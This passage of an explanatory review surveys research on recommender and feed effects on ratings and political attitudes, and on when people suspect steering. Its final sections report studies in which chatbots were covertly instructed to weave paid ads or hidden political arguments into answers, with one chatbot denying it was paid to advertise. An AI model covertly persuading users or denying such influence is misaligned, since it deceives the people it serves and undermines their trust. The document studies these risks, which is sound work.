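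In their 2019 work, Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether other ways of displaying predictions would weaken their influence on users' ratings. They used jokes and raised or lowered the real predictions by one star. When the display showed an exact number, rating drift was 0.80 points higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one. The gap was 0.67 with stars alone, about 0.49 with graphical displays, and 0.45 with a simple two-way verdict, so no display eliminated it. The difference between stars alone and an exact number was not statistically significant in this test, although Bockstedt told Emory Business that stars without a number bring considerably less bias.

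A second experiment repeated the comparison between numbers and graphics but found no significant difference. Predictions influenced people's ratings more when people rated in the same format as the prediction they had just seen. A site could therefore reduce this influence by showing a percentage and asking for a thumbs up or down, though ratings would still shift towards the prediction.

### Turning a feed's algorithm off and on

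Social media feeds usually don't show predicted ratings, so any effect on users has to come from the posts. During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) took a random subset of consenting volunteers off the usual algorithmic feed for three months and gave them a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first.

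The change of feed had large effects on what people saw and did. They spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party and its supporters) did not change significantly. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

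Companion experiments had similar results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes one with 193,880 consenting Facebook users that removed all reshared posts from the treatment group's feeds. Another cut posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third from late September to late December. Neither had a measurable effect on polarisation. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

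The chronological-feed experiment only tested what happens when people who already have an algorithmic feed lose it, though many people took these results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching feeds in both directions, without the platform's cooperation. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

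Among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on several issues. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common, at 40.9% against 33.4%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching had no detectable effect on party identification or affective polarisation.

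The other 3,759 participants had started on the algorithmic feed. Those who switched it off ended up with much the same views as those who kept it, differing by 0.02 SD on the same index. This group was three times as large as the other, so a small sample can't explain why the difference was so small.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes largely from the accounts people follow, because someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts they found through it. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and liberal posts about 3% more often. It showed posts by political activists 27% more often and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those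 of people who had never switched.

This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect, since their volunteers had already been using algorithmic feeds. Leaving a platform altogether does remove the accounts a person follows, and the results are a little different. In another of the 2020 experiments, some users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

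One weakness of this explanation is that participants chose their original feed themselves. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and heavier users of X. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to even out such differences and the asymmetry remained, but they can't rule out that unmeasured traits explain it. For example, people who like to control what they see might choose a chronological feed and also react more strongly when they lose it. The shift also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to be sure.

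The shift in opinions could be a side effect of X's system promoting popular posts. The posts it selected averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for posts in the chronological feed. The experiment also doesn't show that the system had learned to change opinions, or that anyone wanted it to.

### Changing only the hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reranked only one kind of post, whereas swapping one whole feed for another changes many things at once. Their 1,256 participants used X through a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four.

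One experiment, with 727 people, moved flagged posts far down the feeds of its treatment group, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The other, with 529 people, added extra flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Both experiments left feeds unchanged for three days, then applied the treatment for seven. Participants rated their feelings towards people in the opposing party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

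People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals from just above zero to more than four degrees. The similar size of the effects is odd, because the first treatment moved an average of 85 posts a day and the second added only 11. Either a few extra hostile posts have a large effect, or the experiments were too small to show how the effect grows with the number of posts.

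Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys inside the feed. In these surveys, people shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people shown more reported about 5 points more. These differences in emotion were no longer significant in the final survey, a day after the study ended. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

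Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift in warmth to about three years of the rise in partisan hostility in the US. This gives a sense of scale, but that rise has lasted for decades, while the shifts were measured one day after a week of treatment. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, says it is unknown whether the effects persist.

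Affective polarisation changed within a week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but not after seven weeks of X's own algorithm or three months without Meta's. One reason is probably how much the content changed. X's algorithm raised the share of political posts only from 46.5% to 50.2%, whereas one of Piccardi and colleagues' treatments removed nearly all of the most hostile ones. On Facebook, the chronological feed brought more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and these changes may have had opposite effects on polarisation. Politics is also only a small part of what people see on Facebook, but it made up about a third of the posts Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw.

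The outcomes differed too. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about a party, which are old and firmly held, are less likely to change over a short period than opinions about news events. Piccardi and colleagues did change such feelings, but with a stronger and more targeted treatment. Their experiment shows what a feed could do to its users if ranked for that purpose, while Gauthier and colleagues measured the effects of one company's actual feed in the summer of 2023. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes, the researchers Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what was true of Twitter four years ago might not be relevant to X today.

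All of these estimates may also miss effects that build up across a whole population. Iyer notes that people on Meta's chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. An experiment that changes one person's feed can't measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed, and a few weeks is a short time compared with the years many people have spent on these platforms.

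### Sixty-eight accounts with no beliefs

Researchers can also study a feed by using automated accounts in place of human users. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 such accounts through servers in the US. Each was programmed to seek videos about US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, nearly always from one side. An account first searched for matching videos and watched 25 of them. It then scrolled TikTok's main feed for up to an hour a day, for 9 or 15 days. A language model decided whether each video matched, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that did and skipped the rest after a second or two. Most accounts also watched any cooking videos in the feed, as a neutral comparison.

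The recommendations that followed depended on the topic. Among accounts that had started with only a polarising topic, political videos quickly filled 60% to 80% of the feeds of the eight political accounts, which saw 5,117 of them in total. The eight climate accounts saw only six climate videos in total, and cooking videos came to dominate their feeds and those of the vaccine accounts. In the flat-earth accounts, cooking videos outnumbered flat-earth videos after about five days. When accounts had started with both cooking and a polarising topic, cooking dominated from the beginning.

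Political accounts mostly saw videos from their own side, but their feeds did not become more one-sided over time. Four extra accounts watched left-wing and right-wing videos equally, but their feeds leaned left, starting at about −0.7 and ending at about −0.8 on a scale from −1 (all left-wing) to 1 (all right-wing). Pecher and colleagues say this lean may partly reflect which videos were popular during the news events of January 2026.

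Pecher and colleagues call such changes "personalisation drift", which happens in the feed, whereas rating drift happens in the person. The accounts followed the same rules throughout, so a change in the user's taste cannot explain a change in the feed. This also means the audit can't measure a preference shift, since an account has to like every matching video regardless of what it has already watched. A real viewer might have tired of politics after a week, and the feed would probably have changed too. The audit also covers only one country, and TikTok may treat new automated accounts differently from real people.

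### Shown, clicked, liked and believed

Arguments about recommenders often use evidence about one outcome to support a claim about another. Iyer describes a study of 208 million US Facebook users that measured some of these outcomes separately. For each political news link, the researchers counted the people who could have seen it, those who saw it, and those who clicked on it, reacted to it or shared it. Liberals and conservatives became more separated at each step. What people liked and what they believed are different outcomes again, and click logs don't reliably record them.

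| Experiment or audit | Shown | Clicked or used | Liked | Believed or felt about politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues: altered predictions | Researchers chose the number | Not measured | Ratings moved towards the number | Not measured |
| Guess and colleagues: algorithm off | Changed a lot | Fell | Not measured | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | More conservative and activist posts | Rose by 0.14 SD | Not measured | Issue opinions moved by 0.12 SD |
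| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 91% fewer | No significant change | Not measured | 2.11 degrees warmer |
| Pecher and colleagues: automated accounts | Varied by topic | Researchers set the rules | No tastes to measure | No beliefs to measure |

Engagement and attitudes can change separately. People on Meta's chronological feed used the platforms much less, but their political attitudes stayed the same. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, feelings towards the other party changed, while time spent, reposts and favourites did not change significantly. A company that tracked only engagement would have missed this effect. Recommenders in the simulations learned to shift users because it brought more clicks, but the shift in feelings that Piccardi and colleagues measured brought no detectable gain in engagement. Training a recommender on engagement would therefore have done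 little to reinforce that shift, though a larger or longer study might find a gain.

"Liked" is an especially confusing word because it can mean that someone enjoyed an item or only that they clicked a like button. People also click it to support a friend, and Meta's engineers found that people used heart reactions to say goodbye to a chatbot. A rating is closer to a report of enjoyment, but the sitcom experiment shows that a number on the screen can change the rating people give.

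Beliefs are the hardest to measure because researchers have to ask people directly, before and after, and keep a comparison group. Gauthier and colleagues came closest to following the whole path from the feed to what people do and then to what they think. But they could record the feeds of only 599 of the 4,965 participants at the end, and they did not test whether people changed their minds because of the accounts they had begun to follow.

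## What makes people suspect that a system is steering them?

Users can't see how a feed scores posts, or whether a shop's product recommender favours items with high profit margins. Those who suspect steering have usually inferred it from something visible, such as an odd recommendation, a price or a sponsor's name. Much of what psychologists know about such inferences comes from older research on advertisements and salespeople.

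### Seeing a motive

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and how they use what they learn to cope with such attempts. This knowledge affects what they think of both the product and the seller.

*Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, an online summary, describes a "change-of-meaning principle" in Friestad and Wright's model, by which people respond to an action very differently once they recognise it as a persuasion tactic. Its example is Instagram influencers, whose followers took their posts for tips from a friend until they learned about sponsorship. The same could happen to a chat assistant. If it recommends a phone and the user then learns that the phone's maker pays for mentions, the reply contains the same facts, but the user now has a reason to wonder what it left out.

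People can know that an advertiser wants to sell them something without suspecting manipulation. In 1995 the consumer researcher Margaret Campbell studied "inferences of manipulative intent", the conclusion that an advertiser is trying to persuade by unfair means. Her work and later research found that people were more likely to see manipulative intent, and thought less of the brand, when an advertisement revealed its sponsor late, drew attention with something unrelated to the product, or attacked a competitor.

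*Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) found that whether people used what they knew about persuasion to judge a salesperson depended on how easily an ulterior motive came to mind and how much attention they had to spare. When the motive was obvious, busy customers and unoccupied onlookers both took it into account. When it was less obvious, busy customers were less likely to do so, and they thought the salesperson more sincere than the onlookers did.

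Someone scrolling through a feed or typing to a chatbot is probably more like the busy customer. A half-hour interview about recommendations turns that person into an onlooker, so it may bring out suspicions that people seldom have while using an app.

Recognising persuasion doesn't always make people distrustful. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson) reports four studies in which consumers' use of their knowledge about persuasion could make a seller more credible. The effect depends on the tactic, because customers regard some tactics as inherently manipulative but others, such as citing a third party's rankings, as legitimate and informative (Kellogg Insight, 2017). A shop's recommender that displays independent ratings might therefore gain credibility with users who notice the tactic, provided they believe the ratings.

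### Advice that produces the opposite choice

Reactance goes further than a lower opinion of the seller, because people resist or do the opposite. The psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the theory in 1966, argued that when someone removes or threatens a freedom, people want to restore it and often find the restricted option more attractive. Pressure can put people off something they would have chosen anyway. In Brehm's example, Mr Smith often plays golf on Sundays but sometimes putters in his workshop. One Sunday his wife tells him he has to play golf, and he now wants to be in the workshop.

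*Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004) tested whether unsolicited advice has a similar effect. In the first experiment, 130 students compared four granola bars. Bar C scored 9 out of 10 for taste and had 220 calories, so it was clearly better than bar B, which scored 8 and had 365. Bar A was a reasonable alternative to C, with a taste score of 7.5 but only 125 calories. The students then read a strong recommendation for or against bar B or bar C, from either a health magazine or an ordinary shopper at a taste test.

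The three later experiments used only expert advice about the most attractive option, and the last one replaced granola bars with small cars. The table gives the share of students who chose the attractive option.

| Experiment and group | After advice against it | After advice for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: advice from the magazine | 92.9% | 70.6% |
| 1: advice from a shopper | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| 2: students might receive the bar they chose | 95.0% | 65.2% |
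| 2: students might receive a random bar | 44.4% | 75.0% |
| 3: students prone to reactance | 79.3% | 53.3% |
| 3: students less prone to reactance | 35.7% | 62.5% |
| 4: cars, students prone to reactance | 92.0% | 47.1% |
| 4: cars, students less prone to reactance | About 51% | 52.9% |

None of these experiments included a group that received no advice, so part of the gap between the columns could come from people avoiding an option because an expert pushed it, as Mr Smith did with golf. The students who read the shopper's advice offer a rough baseline, because between 59% and 69% of them chose bar C whatever the shopper said. Against that baseline, the magazine's warning seems to have raised the share choosing bar C by about thirty percentage points, but this figure is imprecise because each group had only around sixteen students.

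A shop's recommender promotes products and rarely warns against them, so the magazine's praise for the inferior bar B is a closer parallel to it than a warning would be. The praise also backfired. When students could choose three bars, they took an average of 2.31 of bar C after the magazine recommended bar B and 1.71 after it advised against B.

In the second experiment, students defied the magazine only if their choice counted. Half were told that they might later receive the bar they chose, and the other half that they might receive one picked at random. Students in the random group had no real choice to defend, and more than half avoided bar C after the warning. Those who had a real choice and read the warning found the decision hardest and were the least satisfied, but they were also the most confident, averaging 9.5 out of 10 compared with 7.3 in the other groups.

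Fitzsimons and Lehmann can't rule out that, in the second experiment, the students whose choice counted responded as they did because they cared more and thought harder. In the third and fourth experiments, they measured how much students cared about the type of product, and it made no significant difference, but personality did. Students rated their agreement with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" and "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted." In the third experiment, students who agreed more strongly moved away from the advice, while the others moved towards it. These reactions cancelled out, so about 58% of all the students chose bar C whether the magazine had recommended it or warned against it. A company that looked only at the average response to its recommendations could miss such opposite reactions.

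These students were filling in paper booklets about advice from magazines, so the results apply to recommenders only by analogy. *Pushing Reactance Theory* adds support from a larger group, in a web experiment with 955 people. Reactance theory predicts that people first sense a threat to their freedom and then resist, and this two-step process explained responses to advice better than the alternatives did.

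Still, people often move towards a recommendation, as they did with the made-up predicted ratings in the sitcom experiment. One possible reason is that a predicted rating is only an estimate, whereas "strongly recommends against" is close to an instruction. If so, a chat assistant that firmly advises against a purchase is more likely to provoke reactance than a row of suggested videos. Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) found pushy phrases such as "Call now" in 72% of the ads in America's top ten print magazines, and showed that reactance to such ads depends on the customer's relationship with the brand.

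### Recommendations that don't fit

For *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021) interviewed forty people about services such as Amazon, YouTube, Netflix and Spotify, and asked them to explain recommendations that seemed irrelevant or annoying.

Many of the explanations were innocent. Users thought they might have clicked something by accident, browsed out of boredom, or shared an account with a relative whose tastes got mixed with theirs. They also thought their own tastes might have changed, or that the system might not know them well yet. Others saw a commercial purpose. One said that people pay Facebook to have their posts appear first, and another described irrelevant suggestions as marketing meant to sell extra products.

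An item that doesn't fit therefore makes people look for an explanation, but they don't necessarily conclude that someone is steering them. In an experiment that supports part of this, Liao, Sundar and Walther (2022, *User Trust in Recommendation Systems*) gave 226 people good or bad suggestions from a prototype film recommender. People tended to credit themselves for good recommendations and blame the system for bad ones. But someone can blame a system for poor recommendations without suspecting a hidden purpose.

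A bad recommendation can leave users unsure whether the system failed or is steering them deliberately. For *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners (engineers, software architects and product managers) about a Chinese platform that recommends restaurants and other local services. After seeing a recommendation for something notoriously poor, one user wondered whether the system had broken down or had recommended it on purpose. Another user had little interest in how the system worked most of the time, but wanted an explanation when it made a bad recommendation, to find out whether it was incompetent or had done so deliberately for profit.

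The platform's staff described a third possibility. Popular shops tend to receive most of the recommendations, so engineers give lesser-known ones extra exposure to keep them from leaving the platform. Users can't see this reason, and one said that whenever a new shop appeared in the recommendations, it felt as if the shop was paying a lot of money. Customers can therefore mistake a measure meant to be fair to shops for paid promotion, particularly if the recommended shop doesn't suit them.

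### Prices, paid places and fake reviews

Prices came up repeatedly in Chen and colleagues' interviews. Users suspected the platform of charging customers more once it knew what they regularly bought. One believed iPhone owners sometimes paid extra. Another had found a set meal that cost 25 yuan with a drink in the restaurant but 35 yuan without one on the platform, and decided never to order there again.

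Several users objected to shops paying for a better position. Two gave less attention to the top of the list because they distrusted it. One became highly distrustful after learning that advertisers' money might partly determine the recommendations. Friestad and Wright's model predicts this kind of reinterpretation.

Many users also doubted the reviews. They said shopkeepers offered customers a bottle of water or a kebab in return for praise. Some users relied more on photos and negative reviews, which seemed harder to fake. People see ratings as a legitimate tactic only if they think the ratings are genuine, so the added credibility that Isaac and Grayson found may not extend to a platform like this one.

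The practitioners knew about fake reviews and had a specialist team to handle them. To build trust, they also attached short explanations to recommendations, such as "delicious and hygienic for eating". Many users hadn't noticed the explanations, or thought them useless because they praised the food without saying why it suited the customer. Chen and colleagues argue that practitioners focus mostly on average performance, while users judge the platform by its worst cases. A few bad recommendations can therefore seriously damage trust even if the average is good.

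Experiments suggest that a visible commercial motive matters, but those by Campbell and Kirmani concern salespeople, and Campbell's earlier work concerns advertisements. For recommenders, the evidence here comes mainly from interviews. One participant in Ghori and colleagues' study expected Netflix, which is funded by subscriptions, to recommend things that subscribers would enjoy, but thought that a service funded by advertising might recommend things that grab attention without being good for the user.

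The motives users described in both sets of interviews were mostly commercial. Political motives become easier to see when a platform's ownership is in the news, as when TikTok changed owners, but these interviews offer little evidence about them.

### How folk theories spread

Some of these users had never seen anything suspicious on the platform they were discussing. One said it was common sense that platforms use big data to charge people different prices, and had noticed it on other platforms but never on this one. Another admitted to having no direct evidence, but was convinced that payments influenced the recommendations too much, since good places were missing from them. A third assumed that the platform's recommendations contained unreliable advertising because most platforms' recommendations did.

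Chen and colleagues describe such beliefs as folk theories, which people rely on when nobody explains how the system treats them. The theories also spread by hearsay. The user who suspected that iPhone owners paid more explained, "Most people believe the phenomenon exists, so do I". When enough people repeat a theory, others take its popularity as evidence, which makes it more popular still.

Personalisation makes it hard for users to check whether their suspicions of steering are right. If two friends are recommended different restaurants, the difference could reflect their tastes, their locations, a restaurant's payment to the platform or unfair treatment. A printed menu would at least be the same for everyone. Users can also distrust a platform because of its competitors, and its own good behaviour may do little to change that.

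Some people act on their folk theories about recommenders. One participant in Ghori and colleagues' study, who had no cat, thought that searching for cat food for a friend would affect later recommendations and suggested avoiding such searches. Another chose the opposite of unwanted political recommendations so that the system would register a preference for MSNBC over Fox News. If a recommender treats these actions as ordinary signs of taste, its estimate of the user's preferences will be wrong, much as it is when a predicted rating changes the rating a user gives.

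Both groups of interviewees were small and fairly young. Ghori and colleagues recruited theirs on Reddit and say these interviewees probably know more about technology than the average internet user. The interviews are good evidence of how people reason about recommenders, but not of how many people hold any particular suspicion.

### Knowledge that the user never volunteered

People also become suspicious when a recommendation suggests that the system knows more about them than they expected. Facebook seemed to have inferred that one participant in Ghori and colleagues' study was depressed. The participant looked back through past statuses for a reason and guessed that Facebook might be picking up keywords in posts and comments.

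Torkamaan, Barbu and Ziegler (2019), in *How Can They Know That?*, tested what makes recommendations feel creepy. They asked 171 people to read nine short scenarios about films, hotels or health and rate from 1 to 5 how creepy each would feel. In one, a person searches for a film on a desktop computer, and a few hours later a streaming app recommends that film first.

Scenarios were creepiest when the cause of the recommendation was unclear, such as when someone talks about a subject in general terms and then receives a related recommendation. Scenarios with an unclear cause averaged 3.64 for creepiness, compared with 2.86 for highly accurate recommendations and 2.67 for recommendations that followed a person from one platform or device to another. Health recommendations were creepier than those for films or hotels.

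Participants' accounts help explain why accuracy can be unwelcome. Some people found a perfect match creepy when they couldn't connect it to anything they had told the system. Others worked out the connection and disliked that another platform had been observing them. After a creepy recommendation, people on average didn't think it was a coincidence, and some suspected that the system was spying on them.

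This gives some experimental support to the idea that unexplained knowledge makes people uneasy, but the participants were only imagining the recommendations. Each combination of subject and cause also had only one scenario, so details of a particular story could have affected the results. And creepiness is mainly a feeling about surveillance. Someone might dislike a hotel app knowing about a private conversation without thinking that the app was trying to change their mind, although knowing people's weaknesses is useful for steering them.

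### Controls that don't seem to work

Ghori and colleagues' interviews offer only weak support for the plausible idea that users become suspicious when they press "not interested" and keep seeing the same kind of video. One participant said that deleting search history didn't really help, but that unsubscribing from channels and removing videos from a "watch later" list did, and estimated that doing all three helped by perhaps 50%. Most participants believed that likes, ratings and similar feedback improved their recommendations.

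Control hardly came up in Chen and colleagues' interviews, so they dropped it from their list of values to study. It may matter more once something has gone wrong. In Torkamaan and colleagues' study, people said that a creepy recommendation would make them want more control over future recommendations; their answers averaged 3.99 on a scale where 3 meant no change. Unease can therefore make people want controls, but the study doesn't show whether a useless control makes them suspect manipulation. Testing that would require giving some users a working button and others a button with no effect, then asking both groups what they think the system is for.

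### Measuring the suspicion

Interviews can't show how strongly a whole population suspects manipulation, or whether the suspicion is growing. Researchers need a standard set of survey questions to measure that, and the closest scales measure related attitudes. In *Is this recommended by an algorithm?*, Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese (2021) developed a scale that measures awareness that algorithms select media content, but a user can be fully aware of this and not object to it. Hong's reactance scale, which Fitzsimons and Lehmann used, measures a person's general tendency to resist rather than their opinion of any particular system.

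Another scale, by Langer and König, measures how creepy a situation feels. Torkamaan and colleagues report that its scores rise with privacy concerns and fall when people have more control and can see how a system works. *The Dark Side of Algorithms* (2026) examined how ethical concerns about algorithms heighten people's worries about privacy, and how this affects their trust in health content on social media. Privacy is again only part of the issue, because a system can steer people while collecting very little data.

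A scale of perceived manipulation would need questions about purpose and method, and their wording would depend on the definition of manipulation. If manipulation means hidden influence, a suitable statement might be "This app hides what it is trying to get me to do." Klenk defines it by indifference to people's reasons, so a better statement for his definition might be "The company behind this app doesn't care whether I have a good reason to keep watching." Marianne, the Twitter user who knows that her feed favours emotional posts, would probably reject the first statement and agree with the second, and averaging her two answers would make her look undecided.

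## Do people notice when they are being steered?

A user who suspects a shop of pushing high-margin products may be right or wrong, and so may a user who suspects nothing. Psychologists who study detection call a correct suspicion a hit and unnoticed steering a miss. Suspecting a system that isn't steering anyone is a false alarm, and not suspecting it is a correct rejection.

A hit rate means little by itself. Suppose half the users of a rigged recommender say it is rigged. If half the users of an honest one say the same, people can't tell the two apart, but if only 5% do, people are fairly good at it. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a single measure of how well people discriminate:

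d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. In the example, d′ is 0 if half the honest recommender's users complain and 1.64 if 5% do. Calculating d′ requires a comparison group of users who are not being steered, which many studies of suspicion lack.

### Altered film predictions

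*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley and colleagues, 2003) reports early experiments on the film recommender MovieLens, which Sami outlines in a set of lecture slides, *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009). When users rated films a second time, about 60% of their ratings were consistent with their first ones, and more were consistent when the site showed an accurate prediction. The researchers also randomly raised, lowered or left unchanged the predictions users saw, and users' ratings moved with the changes.

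Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, even though false predictions could influence them. One explanation is that users dismiss a single false prediction as an ordinary mistake but notice a pattern when they see many.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the errors in an unmanipulated recommender's predicted ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.9 stars. It will be wrong by more than 1.5 stars on about 4 films in 40. If someone then adds a star to a third of the predictions and subtracts a star from another third, this rises to about 9 films in 40. A user learns almost nothing from one bad prediction, but nine in forty might make them lose confidence in the site.

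This kind of detection has limits. A user who notices many bad predictions may well conclude that the recommender works poorly, as some users of the Chinese local-services platform did. A shop that inflated the prediction for only one film in forty would barely change the overall pattern.

### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice when a chatbot works paid promotion into its answers. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT. For each new topic, it picked one of ten relevant products at random and prompted the underlying language model to work the product subtly into its answers. It also used the conversation to profile each user's interests and personality, and personalised the advertising to match.

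The 179 participants believed that the study was about the chatbot's personality. In a session of about half an hour, including questionnaires, they did a few short tasks, such as planning a trip or drafting a cover letter, and then used the chatbot as they liked for about three minutes. For 57 people the chatbot had no ads, for 61 it had unlabelled ads, and for 58 it had ads and a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of its answers. About half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5. The group sizes given for these six versions add up to 176, so three people are unaccounted for.

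Between 67% and 88% of people who received ads, depending on the group, noticed products or brands in the chatbot's answers, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Another, who was writing a story, thought a mention of Marvel was simply relevant. Because the ads often came with links, some participants took them for references, and one thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources.

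The label helped less than one might expect. About half of the people who had it (29) neither noticed nor clicked it. The paper's introduction describes them as not noticing any ads, but the detailed results show that it was the label they missed. According to slides for the published version, *Ads That Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues), 51.7% noticed the label and only two people clicked it.

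People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads gave the chatbot higher average scores for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance than any other group, including people who used the same model without ads. They also felt more positive about the products they noticed. Each group had about thirty people, so these rankings are imprecise. In contrast, when GPT-4o scored a smaller model's answers in an automated test, it gave them lower marks in every category if they contained ads.

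The evidence that these ads influenced anyone is weaker than the evidence that people missed them. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants given unlabelled ads by GPT-4o were the most likely to say that the chatbot had changed their minds about something. But the chatbot also gave ordinary advice, and one person's example of its influence was a plan to bake bread using its tips. Only seven participants clicked a link in its answers, though 27 asked follow-up questions about an advertised product.

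Those who did notice the advertising usually had a cue other than the label. One person asked whether the chatbot was a "spokesbot" after it mentioned the same company for the third time. Another recognised the advertising because most chatbots they knew didn't advertise. Ads also stood out when they didn't suit the task. In one cover letter for a teacher, for example, the chatbot wrote that the applicant used the design tool Canva to create classroom materials.

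Asking the chatbot directly was unreliable. About 18 participants asked it about the advertising, and one complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. Although the ads appeared an average of 7.87 times per conversation, participants in all groups were divided about whether they could spot advertising by a chatbot. About a third thought they could, a third thought they couldn't, and the rest said it depended. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that ads might be harder to notice in a commercial chatbot that advertised less often.

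### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A half-hour study can't show whether people notice they are being steered after longer use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chat assistant with web search, voice input and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and their average trust in it rose over that time from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

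The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups. For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The assistant was to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then mention UBI in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if the mention fitted naturally. If a person had no view, the assistant was told to argue a randomly chosen side.

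The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of these people were due to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI). Everyone else was due to have a conversation about autumn. To measure attitudes, the researchers asked three questions about UBI before and after this last conversation, and 81% of participants responded.

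| Outcome | Hidden arguments for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in "trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Rise in "felt biased" | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The hidden arguments had a very small effect (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069 SD). Participants also answered one of the UBI questions every week, and their answers showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

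A weak instruction or a weak model can't fully explain this. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, single conversations with the two models behind the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved attitudes toward universal basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, respectively.

### Why the arguments seldom came up

Velez and colleagues had expected the assistant to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the hidden-argument group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third of them. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention, but the assistant had raised UBI in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

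People mostly used the assistant for topics unrelated to universal basic income (UBI). Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5%. The researchers had chosen UBI because more conversations offer an opening for it than for most political issues. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, so an assistant with a hidden agenda on abortion would have had even fewer chances to act on it.

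Keeping the persuasion hidden also reduced users' exposure to it. A second language model checked whether each mention of UBI sounded natural, and if a mention in the last paragraph of a reply sounded forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. Arguments against UBI were harder to fit in than arguments for it, and often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. As a result, only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued the side it had been given.

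Rarity explains only part of the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received an argument because of the hidden instruction. They did this by dividing the average effect by the difference in exposure between the groups, which was 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

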